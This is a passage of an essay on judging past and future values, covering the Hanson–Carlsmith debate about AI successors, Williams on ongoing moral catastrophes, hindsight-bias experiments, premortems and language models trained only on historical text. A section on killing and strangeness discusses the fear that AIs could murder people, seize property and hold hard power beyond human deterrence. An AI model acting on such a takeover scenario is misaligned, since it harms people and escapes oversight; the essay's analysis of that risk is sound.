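Our approval of the changes since 1300 isn't strong evidence either, because we judge them by values that those changes produced. Even if values changed at random, people at every date would see history as progress, because it had, on balance, moved towards what they happened to believe.

*Moral Catastrophes and Progress* (2020) describes a more hopeful reading by the philosopher Michael Huemer. Slavery, genocidal war and torture as a punishment are much less common than they were, which he takes as a sign that people are moving towards objectively correct values. He may be right, but people whose values had drifted the other way would have their own list of improvements, so such a list can't by itself distinguish progress from drift. In Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, Hanson describes a fear that fits the same history, that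 we have benefited from change so far "but maybe we just got lucky" and shouldn't risk more. He says only that a proposal to stop or control change may be worth considering.

The philosopher Carlsmith (2024) discusses the same point in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, where he responds to Hanson's question of whether we aren't glad that the ancient Greeks didn't force their values on us. Carlsmith answers that almost anyone created with certain values is glad that nobody steered the process towards different ones. If we accidentally created a civilisation devoted to maximising suffering, its members would also be glad that we hadn't interfered.

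He thinks we should ask whether the Greeks, after reflection, would be glad that they hadn't made us more Greek. On one traditional view they would, because Aristotle would come to agree that slavery is wrong if we could sit down with him and explain why. Preventing abolition would therefore have been a mistake by his own standards.

Hanson can't easily accept this defence of change, because he writes in *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, his summary of the debates, that reason has had only a modest influence on past changes in values. If so, Aristotle might understand our reasons perfectly and still be appalled. Carlsmith points out that if the Greeks would have hated our values even on reflection, and we should copy their failure to control the future, then we should expect a future that we would hate even on reflection. Hanson would still have to explain why we should want that future. Step 3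 is therefore strongest in cases where argument and experience would have changed the ancestor's mind, which is where Hanson is least inclined to rely on it.

Philosophers have studied a smaller version of the problem, in which one person's choice changes what somebody will later care about. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, considers a fourteen-year-old girl who is thinking of having a baby. If she does, she will love the child and reasonably be glad she had it. It doesn't follow that she should have a baby now, because her gladness will come from loving a particular person who doesn't exist yet. Harman concludes that someone can reasonably prefer how things turned out even though the alternative would have been better. Likewise, people in a strange future could reasonably love their world, even if we are equally reasonable in not wanting to bring it about.

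Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, tells of an old French circus clown who blessed his father for breaking his legs in childhood to make him walk comically. The father could have predicted this gratitude, but it would not have justified what he did. Howard thinks later approval can help to justify a choice only if we also consider how the person would feel in the other possible futures. The clown would probably have been glad of sound legs too. If people would approve of whichever future we chose, their approval gives us no reason to prefer one.

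Descendants have a further reason not to blame us. *Persons in Prospect* discusses what Parfit called the non-identity problem. If we waste resources now, people in the twenty-second century may have to walk to work and read by candlelight. But with different policies their parents would never have met, so saving the resources could not have benefited those particular people. They could be glad of our choices and still think we had acted badly.

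Some of what they might tell us could still be useful. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, argues that a woman who can't imagine motherhood before experiencing it can still decide rationally by relying on what others tell her of its value. If we could question people from the future, we would do better to ask what their lives were like, and what happened to anyone who disagreed with the majority, than whether they were glad to exist.

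### Killing and strangeness

Many people who fear AI say that Hanson has misdescribed them. They say they welcome new technology but fear that a superintelligent AI will kill everyone. Hanson accuses them of "othering" AIs, or fearing them simply because they are different. Carlsmith distinguishes two fears that this accusation combines. One is that AIs are more likely than future humans to murder people, overthrow governments and seize property. The other is that AIs are more likely than future humans to have values that would make the future worthless.

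The comparison with our ancestors does little to weaken the fear that everyone will be murdered. People went on having children as the villager's world gave way to ours, so some of their descendants can now say that her fears were exaggerated, but nobody could say so if everyone were killed. We also don't need a theory of how values change to see what is wrong with killing everyone, because the villager, her descendants and we would all call it a catastrophe. As Carlsmith puts it, "not all fear is hatred", and if you don't like murder and Bob does, you may reasonably try to stop Bob from gaining power.

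Hanson responds to this fear by arguing that companies will probably design AIs to fit into jobs that people do now, which would make them think and act roughly as people do. He also doubts that kindness keeps the peace among humans. Most working adults could band together, kill the retired and take their savings, but in Quillette he argues that the threat of punishment and the fear of becoming the next target hold them back. He expects the same threats to restrain AIs. Carlsmith objects that Hanson assumes too readily that these threats would still work if AIs held most of the hard power. The law protects the retired because people stronger than their attackers enforce it, and humans might have no such protector against AIs. The history of changing values can't settle this disagreement.

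Hanson counts AIs among our descendants, so even if every human died, there might still be somebody to look back. Greaves, too, doesn't treat the replacement of Homo sapiens as a disaster in itself if the successors are intelligent and sentient. Grace worries that they might not be sentient. She imagines a process that experiences nothing and only makes a number go up, a world that she says would leave out whatever she cares about. Hanson replies that if customers want AIs with real experiences, the easiest way for companies to satisfy them may be to build such AIs. Grace doubts that anyone could add conscious joy so cheaply, or that buyers would think much about the long term. Hanson would still be disappointed by a future of "vast uniformity going to the horizon", in Lantz's paraphrase.

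People who fear worthless values usually accept that human descendants will differ from us, but their fear depends on presuming that those descendants will still share far more with us than AIs would. Hanson asked his Twitter followers about this and found that most of them presumed it but could not explain much about why.

An unexplained belief can still be true. People knew that children resemble their parents long before anyone had heard of genes. The belief at issue here also has a partial explanation, since every human society so far has consisted of people with much the same bodies and brains, who feel pain and raise helpless children. Mowshowitz says he would be mostly fine with a galaxy run on the values of China in 2000 BC, because something about how humans adapt has stayed consistent. Aaronson points out that people still read Plato's dialogues after 2,500 years, and thinks Plato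 might find our world ordinary after living in it for a decade.

Hanson says that many people would expect Plato to come to share our opinions because he was human, but would not expect the same of minds less like ours. He sees no "unmodifiable 'human core'" that would limit how much our descendants can change. If they redesign their own bodies and brains, whatever has kept human values similar until now may no longer do so. He also expects early AIs to share many of our values and habits, since companies will build them to feel comfortable to humans. Carlsmith thinks this claim needs more argument, because training a system to do human work doesn't guarantee that it will want what humans want.

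Hanson says that people who expect doom from AI must believe that AIs would drift out of bounds and that humans without AI would not. This is a stronger belief than they need. Someone who gives AI successors a 60 per cent chance of ending up with worthless values, and human successors 20 per cent, has good reason to fear AI more. But she can't treat the human future as safe, and if drift is the main problem, pausing AI would still leave a 20 per cent chance of worthless values. In a later essay, Carlsmith observes that the mistrust behind worries about AI tends to spread to humans too.

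If we did expect human values to drift until the future was worthless to us, Carlsmith says, we would have a reason to exert more control over it. We could do this while leaving room for changes that we would endorse on reflection, so it needn't fix today's opinions for ever. It also wouldn't mean brainwashing anybody. He imagines a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who wants only to make paperclips. Someone who diverts the boulder to a button that creates Bill, who has ordinary moral principles, hasn't changed Sally's mind, because she never existed.

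Hanson thinks such control is neither feasible nor fair. He says that if people in 1960 had decided what all future computers could be like, it would probably have gone badly, because they had to build computers to learn about them. Carlsmith rejects parts of Hanson's critique but thinks he is "pointing at a real discomfort". We would resent it if the villager had been able to choose our values, even though she meant well.

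### People who look back from the stars

The imagined judge can also come from the far future. Carlsmith (2021), in *On future people, looking back at 21st century longtermism*, supposes that humanity survives and spreads through the galaxies, where its descendants do profoundly good things for hundreds of billions of years. When they study the twenty-first century, they find that it held serious dangers, which people could have made better or worse. They also find that no other species would have built anything comparable if humanity had failed. He imagines their astonishment that their whole history once depended on some ten billion people on one planet, and that those people "barely noticed".

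His essay is about longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future should be one of our main moral priorities. He wrote it for readers who accept that the future could be vast and is now in danger, but who feel nothing about it. If the Earth stays habitable for 100 million years and supports ten billion people a century, 10^16 people are still to come, about a million times as many as are alive today. Hardly anyone is moved by that number, but imagining one of those people reading about us may help a reader feel what it stands for, much as a letter from one refugee can move people more than a count of refugees.

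Carlsmith's image of our descendants gives no evidence that the danger is real. He calls it a mixture of thought experiment and fantasy, and says it isn't a forecast or an argument. He assumes that the future will be immense and good, that the risk this century is high and that our actions can reduce it. Someone who doubts any of these assumptions, as Thorstad doubts that the risk will ever fall, can just as vividly imagine descendants who are puzzled that we were so frightened.

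We also decide what our imagined descendants conclude about us. The villager could be appalled by us, but Carlsmith's descendants share our sense of what matters. He admits that real descendants need not think in our terms. He expects them to notice our follies too, including money and effort spent on preventing catastrophes that were never going to happen. In a worse future, they might find our hopes naive or sad.

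Real descendants' verdicts would also suffer from the selection effect that distorts survivors' evidence, because extinction leaves no one to say that the warnings should have been louder. Carlsmith's story partly makes up for this, because his descendants think about how nearly they failed to exist. But they can do so only because he has told them what the risk was.

### Wrongs that nobody has noticed yet

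*The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (Williams, 2015) gives a more direct reason to take our descendants' opinions seriously. Williams defines a moral catastrophe as serious, large-scale wrongdoing for which many members of a society share responsibility. He argues that we are probably taking part in one without knowing it.

His inductive argument is that nearly every past society did so. The Romans kept slaves and crucified people, yet prided themselves on being civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice. Hundreds of generations have thought their values were right, and he finds it hard to believe that ours is the first to be correct. He admits that he is not a historian and that this is largely his impression.

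His other argument needs no history. Suppose we are 95 per cent sure of each of 15 separate claims, for example that our prisons, our treatment of animals and our neglect of the world's poor are not moral catastrophes. If the claims are independent, the chance that all 15 are true is

0.95^15 ≈ 46 per cent

so there is about a 54 per cent chance that we are badly wrong about at least one. The result depends on how the possible mistakes are related. If they exclude one another, as punishing criminals far too harshly excludes punishing them far too leniently, the chance of at least one is 75 per cent (15 × 5). If they all stand or fall together, because they all rest on the same error, it is only 5 per cent. Williams thinks that his figures are conservative, because a full list would be much longer, some items on it would deserve much more than 5 per cent, and many would exclude one another.

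Both arguments assume that there are moral facts we can be wrong about, and Williams says so openly. A commenter on a blog post also called *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* replies that people in 100 years may well condemn us, but that there is "no one true reference frame". If values only drift, we can infer by induction that our descendants will disapprove of us, but their disapproval, like the villager's, would not be the discovery of a moral fact.

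If Williams is right about the moral facts, some of what would horrify us in the future might be people correcting our mistakes, which is another reason not to treat horror as proof. But his induction applies to our descendants too. If nearly every society has had serious blind spots, theirs probably will, and the first generation without any may be a long way off. He gives us a reason to defer to people who have learned more and thought harder than we have, but coming later guarantees neither. For example, a future society whose rulers had controlled every school for 500 years might understand less than we do.

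Williams wants societies to make faster intellectual progress, especially in ethics, and to stay rich and flexible enough to change course once they find a mistake. He doesn't recommend guessing what later people will believe and following those beliefs now. He also rejects avoiding wrongdoing by doing as little as possible, or even by letting humanity die out, since that would end any chance of doing better.

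Williams's example of what to avoid is the Corwin Amendment, which the US Congress passed in 1861 to try to prevent a civil war. If the states had ratified it, the federal government could never have abolished slavery, and the amendment was written to prevent anyone from amending it later. He thinks that even people who favoured slavery should have opposed this, because they might have turned out to be wrong. The same objection applies to an AI company or a world government that fixed its own values permanently, however admirable they seemed. It does not apply to descendants who shock us but can still change their minds. The loss in their case is not yet permanent, and only a permanent loss would be an existential catastrophe.

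## How accurately people can imagine another era's view

We are guessing at the views of the villager of 1300 who grieves that nobody prays for the dead, the donor of 1600 who believes in witches, and the descendants who study us from other galaxies. If we guess wrongly, we learn about our own assumptions and not about whether civilisation is doomed. Psychologists have tested how well people can set aside what they know, and historians have found beliefs that we would not think to attribute to a Roman or a medieval monk.

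### What knowing the outcome does

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the first experiments on hindsight bias in 1975, and *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003) reprints them. Students at two Israeli universities read passages of about 150 words. One described the war of 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal, another a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967, and two more described patients in therapy. Fischhoff chose events obscure enough that the students were unlikely to know what had happened. The students divided 100 per cent among four possible outcomes by how likely they thought each was. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a final sentence that gave a different outcome to each group as the true one, so three of the four read something false.

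In all 24 comparisons, the extra sentence raised the probability that students gave to the outcome it reported. The average rise was 10.8 percentage points, and the odds roughly doubled. Students who read only the passage gave a British victory a 34 per cent chance, while those who also read that the British had won gave it 57 per cent. The extra sentence also changed which facts seemed important. The passage mentioned that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who read that the British had won rated the importance of this fact at 5.8 out of 7, compared with 4.1 among those who read that the Gurkhas had won.

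Fischhoff then asked 80 more students to answer as they would have if they hadn't known the outcome. The average shift was 9.2 points. He asked another 94 to guess how students elsewhere, who didn't know the outcome, had answered, and the shift was 8.7 points. This second task is very close to asking what people in 1960 would have thought. Neither shift was significantly smaller than the original 10.8 points.

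Later studies have found hindsight bias many times, but it is not large. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17 between knowing the outcome and judging it more likely. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found a difference of 0.39 standard deviations. These results nearly agree, since a correlation of 0.17 corresponds to about 0.35 standard deviations. If we picked one person who knew the outcome and one who didn't, the first would give the outcome the higher probability about 61 times in 100, assuming that estimates follow a bell curve. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham calculated that at most 7 to 27 per cent of people, depending on the task, would make a different decision because of the bias.

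Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's second experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, found a difference of 0.60 standard deviations among 890 participants. One of the failures, *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025), had 431 participants in Brazil. Its planned comparisons found no difference, and pooling them gave a difference of only 0.12. Both failed studies also measured symptoms of depression and their designs look alike, so they may not be fully independent. Hindsight bias is well supported, but the 10.8-point figure comes from a few short passages and may not hold for every question.

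*Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff's own review, concludes that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, and Guilbault and colleagues found that the bias was no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it. However, Roese and Vohs report in *Hindsight Bias* (2012) that people show less of it after considering other explanations for what happened. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* (2022), Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler asked participants to judge the same scenarios several times. Participants' estimates fell when they were told to judge in foresight after being told to judge in hindsight. People can apparently set aside some of what they know about the outcome.

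### How worried to have been in 1960

A reader in 2026 knows that there was no nuclear war after 1960 and that the population did not become infinite. Suppose a well-informed person in 1960 would have put the chance of some such catastrophe by now at 30 per cent, or odds of 7:3 against. If knowing the outcome leads the reader to double those odds to 14:3, the reader will think that the person in 1960 would have put the chance at about 18 per cent.

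This makes us unfair to people who were frightened in 1960, and it can also make us too lenient towards a modern doom argument. If we think anyone sensible in 1960 would have seen through the argument's reasoning, we may wrongly conclude that it would have misled nobody and let it pass the earlier-date test.

Roese and Vohs report that a surprising outcome can strengthen hindsight bias, but only once people have found a coherent explanation for it. Dean Spears's explanation of why population growth slowed is coherent and may be right, but after reading it, we find it hard to imagine not expecting the slowdown. We should therefore be careful about inferring that most people in 1960 could have expected it.

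Roese and Vohs say that hindsight is useful for present and future decisions but misleading when we judge what somebody should have known earlier. A doctor treating a tumour should look at the latest X-ray, but shouldn't use it to blame a colleague for missing the tumour on an older, unclear one. Similarly, the slowdown in population growth is a good reason not to extrapolate that growth today, but it isn't evidence that a reader of the 1960 equation was foolish.

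No experiment can tell us how worried that reader should have been. Fischhoff's example is the chance of nuclear war in the 1960s. Nobody can disprove an estimate of zero, 7 per cent or 98.6 per cent, and we can rule out only 100 per cent. We know which way the bias pushes our guess, but we can't measure how far off the guess is because we don't know the right answer.

Even people who lived through an event misremember how likely they thought it was. In early 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate the likelihood of various events on President Nixon's upcoming trips to China and the Soviet Union, such as a meeting with Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they asked the same people to recall their estimates. People remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed hadn't. Kennedy's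 odds of war over Cuba also come from a later recollection. If his memory worked like theirs, he thought war was more likely during the crisis than he said afterwards.

Hindsight bias doesn't always favour the critic of doom. Cowen says that nobody in 1450 could have foreseen what printing would do. Hindsight tends to make those effects look obvious, so the bias can't be what convinced him.

### Questions the Romans would have heard differently

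To reason like a Roman, someone would have to adopt the assumptions of the time as well as forget the outcome. Tom Moynihan, who wrote the history of extinction in The Conversation, argues that before about 1700 most thinkers assumed that the universe was as full of value as it could be. They believed that other worlds had people like us and that a species that disappeared would return. Galileo called an uninhabited world "naturally impossible" because it would be morally unjustifiable. In 1750 a British astronomer wrote that the destruction of the Earth would matter no more to the universe than births and deaths matter on Earth.

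Some ancient writers seem to hold modern views until we read further. The Roman poet Lucretius was a materialist who expected the world to fall apart one day. But he also held that nature makes nothing only once, that no kind of creature has a last member, and that other worlds have peoples of their own. If we asked him whether humanity could end, he might well say yes, but he would mean that the humans of this world would die while others lived elsewhere. Somebody collecting ancient opinions on extinction could mistake his answer for agreement with Parfit about what would be lost.

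According to Moynihan, the assumption weakened during the eighteenth century. Geologists found that the Earth had a history and that life had not always existed on it, and evidence grew that many species had gone extinct. In 1802 the astronomer Wilhelm Olbers proposed that the asteroids were the remains of a shattered planet. He was wrong, but astronomers could now consider a dead world possible. Mary Shelley published the first full-length novel about human extinction, *The Last Man*, in 1826. Moynihan credits the Russian writer Vladimir Odoevskii with first proposing, in the 1830s and 1840s, that humanity might destroy itself with its own technology. An earlier-date test in which someone in 1700 worries about technological extinction therefore relies on an idea that nobody is known to have written down until more than a century later.

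Earlier people may still have been able to understand the question. In 1750 the French scholar Claude-Nicolas Le Cat described cycles in which the Earth is ruined and renewed, and did not say whether humans would come back. A shocked reviewer asked whether the Earth would "be re-peopled with new inhabitants". The reviewer evidently took their return for granted, but understood the alternative as soon as Le Cat left it open. A Roman might have understood it too if somebody had explained it. People of the same era also disagreed. David Hume wrote in 1754, some years before Diderot's dinner party, that humans would share in extinction with every animal and vegetable. The surviving evidence comes from people who wrote books, so it leaves out what most farmers and soldiers believed.

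There are two ways to put a reasoner in the past. We can try to reconstruct a real person, with that person's beliefs and gaps in knowledge, or we can take a modern reasoner, with modern concepts, and give her only the evidence available at an earlier date. The table shows which of these the main tests need.

| Test | Who has to do the judging | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The doomsday argument at AD 1 | A modern reasoner with a Roman's birth rank | Choosing the possible totals with hindsight |
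| Extrapolating population from 200 BCE | A modern reasoner with Neolithic figures | Supplying figures nobody had |
| Whether people in 1960 should have been alarmed | A real person of 1960 | Knowing what happened next |
| Whether anyone in 1450 could foresee the effects of printing | Real people of 1450 | Missing those who saw part of it |
| Whether a villager of 1300 would hate our world | A real villager, shown the present | Giving her our values or a caricature of hers |

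The first two tests need hardly any imagination. Gott's rule gives the same bound for a birth rank of 55 billion whoever does the calculation, so neither our hindsight nor the Romans' ignorance of the rule affects the result. But we can't learn anything about Romans from these tests. The claim that the doomsday argument "would have terrified the Romans" is a historical one, and a Roman who expected humans to return after dying out might not have been frightened.

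The other three tests depend on how real people of the era would have responded, so they become unreliable if the imagined person reasons like a modern one. An author who imagines the villager calmly weighing lower child mortality against the loss of the Latin Mass may already have made her too much like himself. The only way to check is against records of what people of her time wrote or did, and very few survive for most villagers of 1300.

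### Imagining that the disaster has already happened

We can also imagine that a future event has already happened and explain why it did. Psychologists call this prospective hindsight. It is the basis of the premortem, in which a team assumes that its plan has failed and each member writes down why.

Gary Klein, the psychologist who devised the premortem, wrote in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2007 that imagining that an event has already occurred makes people 30 per cent better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes. He credited a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, *Back to the Future*. Neither that figure nor any mention of correctness appears in its abstract. The researchers separately varied whether an event was in the past or the future and whether it was certain or uncertain. Placing it in the past or the future made little difference.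 When the event was certain, people gave longer explanations, and a higher proportion of their reasons referred to particular episodes. Longer explanations aren't necessarily more correct, and nobody can check the reasons for an event that hasn't happened.

Fischhoff had similarly moved events between past and future in five other experiments and found no effect on how likely people thought them. So if we ask someone to imagine looking back from 2100, the date probably has little effect on their answer. The words "civilisation has collapsed" affect it more, because they present a possibility as a fact that needs explaining.

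Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the premortem in 2010 by asking students to assess a plan for handling a flu epidemic at a university. A premortem lowered the students' confidence in the plan more than other methods of criticism, such as listing its advantages and drawbacks. That is useful when planners are overconfident, as they often are. But no epidemic tested the plan, so the study doesn't show that the students' lower confidence was more accurate.

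This is a serious limitation for a doom argument. Fischhoff's students raised their estimates of an outcome's probability when told it had happened, even if it hadn't. If vividly imagining a collapse affected us as strongly, someone who began by giving collapse a 5 per cent chance would end at about 9 per cent without learning anything about the world. The same person could imagine a flourishing civilisation in 2100, explain how it came about, and then think collapse less likely.

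A premortem on civilisation is therefore a reasonable way to find causes of collapse that a forecaster has overlooked, but it gives a poor estimate of how likely collapse is. Anyone who does one should write down their probability of collapse first, and revise it afterwards only if the premortem turns up a cause that the original estimate left out.

### Forecasts that people wrote down

The simplest way to avoid having to imagine what people thought is to read what they wrote before they knew the outcome. In the Nixon study, too many of the events that people had originally called extremely unlikely went on to happen, but almost none of the events they later remembered calling extremely unlikely had happened. From memory alone, they would have concluded that the trips had brought few surprises and that they were good forecasters.

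Written forecasts have also been useful for studying predictions of doom. The Forecasting Research Institute could show that superforecasters had underestimated AI only because their forecasts were on record. Without that record, some of them would probably have wrongly remembered expecting AI to win the mathematics medal.

But we can only read what people chose to write down and others chose to keep. Von Foerster's article survives because it was startling, while a demographer who privately expected growth to slow around 1970 may have left no record. People in the past also rarely gave probabilities. Baldwin said the next war would wipe out European civilisation, but we don't know whether he would have put the chance at 60 per cent or 95. We have to guess, knowing how the war turned out.

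### Predicting the past without knowing it

When no forecast survives, a researcher can describe a past situation to people who don't know how it ended and ask them to predict the outcome. Fischhoff did this with his comparison groups. His paper gives the real outcomes, so we can compare these groups' accuracy with that of students who had read what happened.

| Event | Probability of the real outcome, blind | Probability, after reading it |
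|---|---|---|
| British–Gurkha war | 34% | 57% |
| Near-riot in Atlanta | 11% | 31% |
| First patient in therapy | 34% | 46% |
| Second patient in therapy | 27% | 42% |
| Average | 27% | 44% |

With four outcomes to choose from, someone who knew nothing would give each a 25 per cent chance. The students who weren't told the outcome did barely better, which suggests that the passages contained very little evidence about what would happen. The students who were told had read the same passages, but thought the real outcome fairly predictable. Four events are too few to measure anyone's skill, but they show how a blind forecast can separate what the evidence supported from what knowing the outcome adds.

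This method suits small and forgotten events. A researcher could disguise 50 ancient states, give volunteers the facts known about each at some date, and ask which would fall within a century. This would test Kemp's claims about inequality more fairly than asking a historian who knows that Rome fell. But a researcher can't hide from volunteers that humanity survived the twentieth century, because they are alive themselves. The person who writes the passages also knows what happened and may favour the facts that now seem relevant, as Fischhoff's students did when they rated the officers' caution.

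### Models that have read only old books

A language model might better approximate a reader who doesn't know what happened next. It learns to predict text from a large collection of writing, so if that collection stops in 1913, the model should contain nothing about the First World War. *Pretraining Language Models on Historical Text* (2026) introduces TypewriterLM, trained only on English from before 1913. Boing Boing's *Researchers built a language model that thinks it's still 1930* (2026) describes Talkie, which Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from before 1931, because later American works are still in copyright. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents models of Polish from before 1918, also mentions Ranke-4B, a family of models with cut-offs ranging from 1913 to 1946. With such a family, a researcher could put the same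 question to models that differ mainly in how much of the century they cover.

The main evidence so far is about how well these models predict text. A model needs more bits per byte to encode text to which it assigns a low probability, so a higher figure means a more surprising text. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares several models on text from before and after their cut-offs.

| Model | Cut-off | Bits per byte before | Bits per byte after | Increase |
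|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.65 | 1.96 | 19% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 1.46 | 2.04 | 40% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 1.24 | 1.60 | 30% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 1.14 | 1.61 | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 (a modern model) | 2023 | 0.86 | 1.21 | 42% |

Every model performs worse on later text than on text from its own period, as expected if its training data mostly excluded later knowledge. The size of this drop in performance is difficult to interpret. Later text in the training data would make the drop smaller, but TimeCapsuleLLM's small drop could also come from its poor performance on text from its own period. The drop also doesn't measure how strange the later era would have seemed at the time, because it is about as large for a modern model on text from after 2023 as for Talkie on text from after 1930.

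*Introducing talkie* describes something closer to a test of foresight. It measures the model's surprise at nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times*. Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s. This may be because the events of the 1950s were hard to foresee from 1930, or because their descriptions contain words such as "Sputnik" that had hardly ever been printed in English by then. The same event described in older words would surprise the model less, so its surprise at a description does not measure the probability it would give the event.

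Small models also write badly. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) tested GPT-1914, which was trained on books from 1880 to 1914. GPT-1914 imitated the style of the period much better than a modern model did, but its text was less coherent. A model that can't follow an argument can't show whether a doom argument would have convinced people in 1914, even if it sounds like them.

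Later knowledge can enter a model's training at several points. A scan of an 1890 novel may include an introduction from 1950, or a library may have recorded the wrong date. After the first stage of training, developers usually teach a model to answer questions by showing it examples, and if a modern model wrote them, they carry modern assumptions. *Pretraining Language Models on Historical Text* treats such leakage as a central problem. Its remedies include cleaning the collection and teaching the model to answer in a way meant to stay consistent with its period. Broadstreet's *History LLMs*, on a Zurich project that aims to reconstruct what people in the past believed, also calls for enforced cut-off dates and systematic checks for anachronism.

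Hindsight can enter through the question even when it has been removed from the training text. Someone who asks a model trained on text up to 1913 how likely a general European war is within five years has chosen that subject and period because they know about 1914. It would be fairer to ask about a hundred possible events, most of which never happened, and check whether the model gives the war a higher probability than the rest. Even then, the answers would reflect what people published, so they would miss the fears a general kept private in 1913.
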